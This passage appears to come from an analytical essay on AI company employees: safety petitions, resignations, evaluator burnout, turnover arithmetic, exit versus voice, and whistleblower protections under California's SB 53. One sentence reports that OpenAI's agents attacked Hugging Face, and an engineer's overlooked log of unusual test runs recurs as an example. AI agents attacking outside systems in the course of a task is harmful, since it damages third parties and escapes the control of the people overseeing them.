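Other employees organised. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 people at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier". The Irish Times describes staff at rival companies meeting at private dinners and in encrypted chats, and some urging their executives to pause development. Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, which aims to help workers hold companies to their safety commitments. She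 encouraged people thinking of leaving to consider what influence they would have if they stayed.

This counts against the strongest form of the third view. If organisations simply reshaped their staff, fewer people should have protested, especially among researchers with so much equity. But the protesters may be exceptional, and thousands of others did not sign anything.

### Exhaustion

Good motives can also fail because people are tired. David Robinson, who was responsible for the safety reports on a dozen OpenAI model releases, resigned in October 2026. He wrote that he and his colleagues had rushed from one release to the next with little time to consider fundamental changes. He thought AI companies should run more like nuclear power plants or busy airports, where an ordinary human mistake does not lead to disaster.

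Kommersant's *Сотрудники ИИ-компаний жалуются на стресс из-за психологического давления*, which relays a Financial Times report, describes similar strain at the AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests new models. Several staff took sick leave because of stress. One former employee said that believing you are working on the world's most important problem can create a stressful and sometimes toxic culture. The institute sells nothing and gives its staff no shares, so neither profit nor equity explains the problem there. But it has to test models on a schedule set largely by the companies racing to release them.

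An exhausted evaluator may care about safety as much as ever and still not read the log of four unusual test runs. Adding evaluators would help her more than choosing more devoted ones, who are perhaps the most likely to work until they are ill.

### Whether staff pressure changed the companies

Four days after Coxon's announcement, Dario Amodei published an essay calling for AI companies to slow the pace at which they improve their models. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind quickly agreed. OpenAI also changed its political stance. Curi reports that it backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last moment, a bill on independent auditing in California. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a political group that favoured the AI industry and that some researchers had openly criticised.

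Researchers told Curi that they had helped change OpenAI's position. An investor in the company said that chief executives have to take safety seriously to keep their best researchers, which is a plausible explanation. But the employees have an interest in claiming credit, and OpenAI says that its policies follow from what it sees in its own technology. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July, two months before Coxon resigned. Politicians and the public were already turning against AI companies, and executives who expected regulation had a reason to help write it.

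The timing of Amodei's essay is also weak evidence. He had called for regulation before, and he may well have started writing the 3,800-word essay before Coxon said anything. Brockman's decision is better evidence that staff pressure had an effect, because the employees' complaint was so specific, though the group also had critics outside the company.

The terms the executives agreed to are more informative than the timing. Many employees wanted a pause, but their leaders offered to slow down together with their rivals, as one would expect from the race between the two careful leaders. Staff pressure probably made it harder for the executives to do nothing, but it couldn't remove their fear of slowing down alone.

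Curi took OpenAI's dismissal of three employees in October as a sign that the company would tolerate only so much dissent.

### How departures change a workforce

Suppose 400 of a company's 1,000 employees are strongly motivated by safety. They leave at a rate of 20% a year, while the other 600 leave at 10%. If the company replaces nobody, 205 of the 400 and 437 of the 600 remain after three years, so the motivated share has fallen from 40% to 32% even though nobody's motives have changed.

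Even if the company replaces the people who leave and 40% of the recruits are motivated by safety, the same share as among the original staff, the share in the company falls to 34% in three years and eventually settles at 25%. To keep it at 40%, the company would need 57% of its recruits to be motivated by safety, because 57% of the people leaving are.

The effect on the company depends on whether a team needs one motivated person or a majority. If the share of staff motivated by safety drops from 40% to 32%, the chance that a randomly chosen team of five includes at least one of them falls only from 92% to 85%, but the chance that they are a majority falls from 32% to 19%. The company would still have people to notice the four odd runs, but they would more often lose the argument about what to do next.

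These departure rates are invented, and no AI company publishes rates by motive. Resignations over safety attract far more attention than departures for better offers, so newspaper reports can't show which group leaves faster. If the people who care least about safety are also the readiest to move for money, the share of staff who care about it could even rise.

### What people achieve after leaving

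The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that members of a failing organisation can leave or complain, and that the people who care most about quality are often the first to leave. Their departure deprives the organisation of its best critics when it needs them. But complaints carry more weight if the people making them could leave.

Kokotajlo, who had complained to OpenAI's leaders, recalled that they were good at listening carefully to everyone, agreeing and then doing nothing. An employee whose complaints are handled this way gives up little influence by resigning, though she loses access to computing power and unreleased models, and some of her standing in the field.

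Some people who left AI companies have found useful work elsewhere. Engels joined an organisation that had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, and planned to study whether companies' current safeguards are good enough. Chughtai said he would help bring more people into work on the most serious risks, according to DNA India's *‘AI can kill us all’* (2026). Miles Brundage, who left OpenAI in 2024, founded AVERI to develop independent audits of AI companies. An outside auditor who knows from experience how a company hides its problems probably does more for safety than one more worried employee would.

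Coxon got more publicity by leaving than he could have by staying. In the following days, members of Congress from both parties called for investigations or new rules. He was a capabilities researcher who had been at the company for four months and had little internal influence to lose, so in his case the choice looks easy. But later resignations will attract less attention, and eventually hardly any.

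The balance is different for someone like Hubinger, who leads a research team, can see the newest models and can contradict his employer in public without losing his job. If he left, Anthropic would choose his replacement. A company also benefits from keeping such people because their presence reassures applicants and customers, and they could fairly ask for real authority in return.

### What the mission requires

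Coxon had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but he objected to how it understood its mission. Outlook Business' *AI Firms Gambling With Our Lives* quotes him saying that people at Anthropic understand the stakes but "believe no one else will act responsibly", and so think they must build the technology themselves.

Jeff Wu, who worked at OpenAI for six years and then at Anthropic, said OpenAI played down the most extreme risks because the benefits would be so great, while Anthropic stressed the risks and portrayed OpenAI and China as irresponsible. Both arguments ended with the company building a more powerful model. Kokotajlo compared this reasoning to a debt, in which a company takes risks now to gain power and promises to use that power for good later. The company can always delay keeping that promise as long as a competitor is still in the race.

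Anthropic answers that it is creating "a race to the top on safety". A spokesperson told Nolan that the company wants to show that a careful developer can succeed commercially, so that others have to compete on safety too. Some evidence supports this. OpenAI and Anthropic both promised to admit embedded evaluators, and Amodei says that rivals have copied Anthropic's policies after losing recruits to it. A company without advanced models could hardly have put such pressure on them.

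However, competition on safety works best on what applicants and customers can see. A rival can copy a published policy in a week without letting anyone spend two more days on a test. This competition also doesn't help much if Anthropic's own models make every other company hurry.

The disagreement is largely about how reckless the rivals are. In the example of the two leaders, the only reason to race was the belief that the other company was more dangerous. People at Anthropic may be right about their rivals, but they are badly placed to judge, because believing their rivals are reckless justifies their work and their shares. Coxon says excessive fear of OpenAI and China serves to justify moving faster, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. A sincere sense of mission doesn't correct this error and may make it harder to notice.

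One test of a company's motives would be whether it states in advance what evidence would make it stop even if its rivals carried on. Without such a limit, the company can use the argument that someone worse would otherwise win to excuse almost any risk slightly smaller than the rival's.

### Legal protection for people who speak up

An employee who finds a danger shouldn't have to choose between resigning and staying silent. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter asking for the right to warn the public. They pointed out that whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal acts, while many of the risks they worried about came from acts that were not yet illegal.

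California has since closed part of this gap. SB 53, its law on the most advanced AI models, took effect in January 2026. It forbids the companies that train these models from punishing certain employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe the danger exists but doesn't have to be right. She can report it to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, or someone inside the company with the power to investigate. The law also protects reports that the company has broken SB 53, and it bars contracts that would prevent any of these reports.

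The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on the company's response.

Other laws cover narrower cases. Federal law protects employees of listed companies who report fraud against shareholders. This has included Anthropic's staff since the company went public, and some of them could also qualify for an award. California protects employees in general who report what they reasonably believe is illegal. The European Union's whistleblower protections were due to cover breaches of its AI Act from August 2026.

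SB 53 would leave several gaps in protection for the engineer with the four odd runs. It protects only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who came across the log by chance might not qualify. It also protects her only once she has reasonable cause to think the runs show a danger, so she would not be covered during the two days she needs to find out. The law would not cover a social media post like Coxon's, or a conversation with an outside evaluator who has no authority over her.

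Even so, legal protection can make a large difference to people who already want to report. Suppose an engineer with $2 million in unvested equity thinks she has a 20% chance of being dismissed if she reports a fault. She would give up $300,000 to protect users, but her expected loss is $400,000, so she stays silent. If the law cuts the chance of dismissal to 5%, her expected loss falls to $100,000 and she reports the fault. A colleague who doesn't care about users would stay silent even if his job were safe, because he would gain nothing by reporting.

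Protecting people who report problems therefore helps most when a company has hired people with good motives, who can do little without that protection. But it is hard to keep reports anonymous. If only one engineer has opened the log, everyone will know who reported it. A company could have several evaluators read every log before a release, which would hide the source of a report and make it more likely that somebody noticed the four runs.
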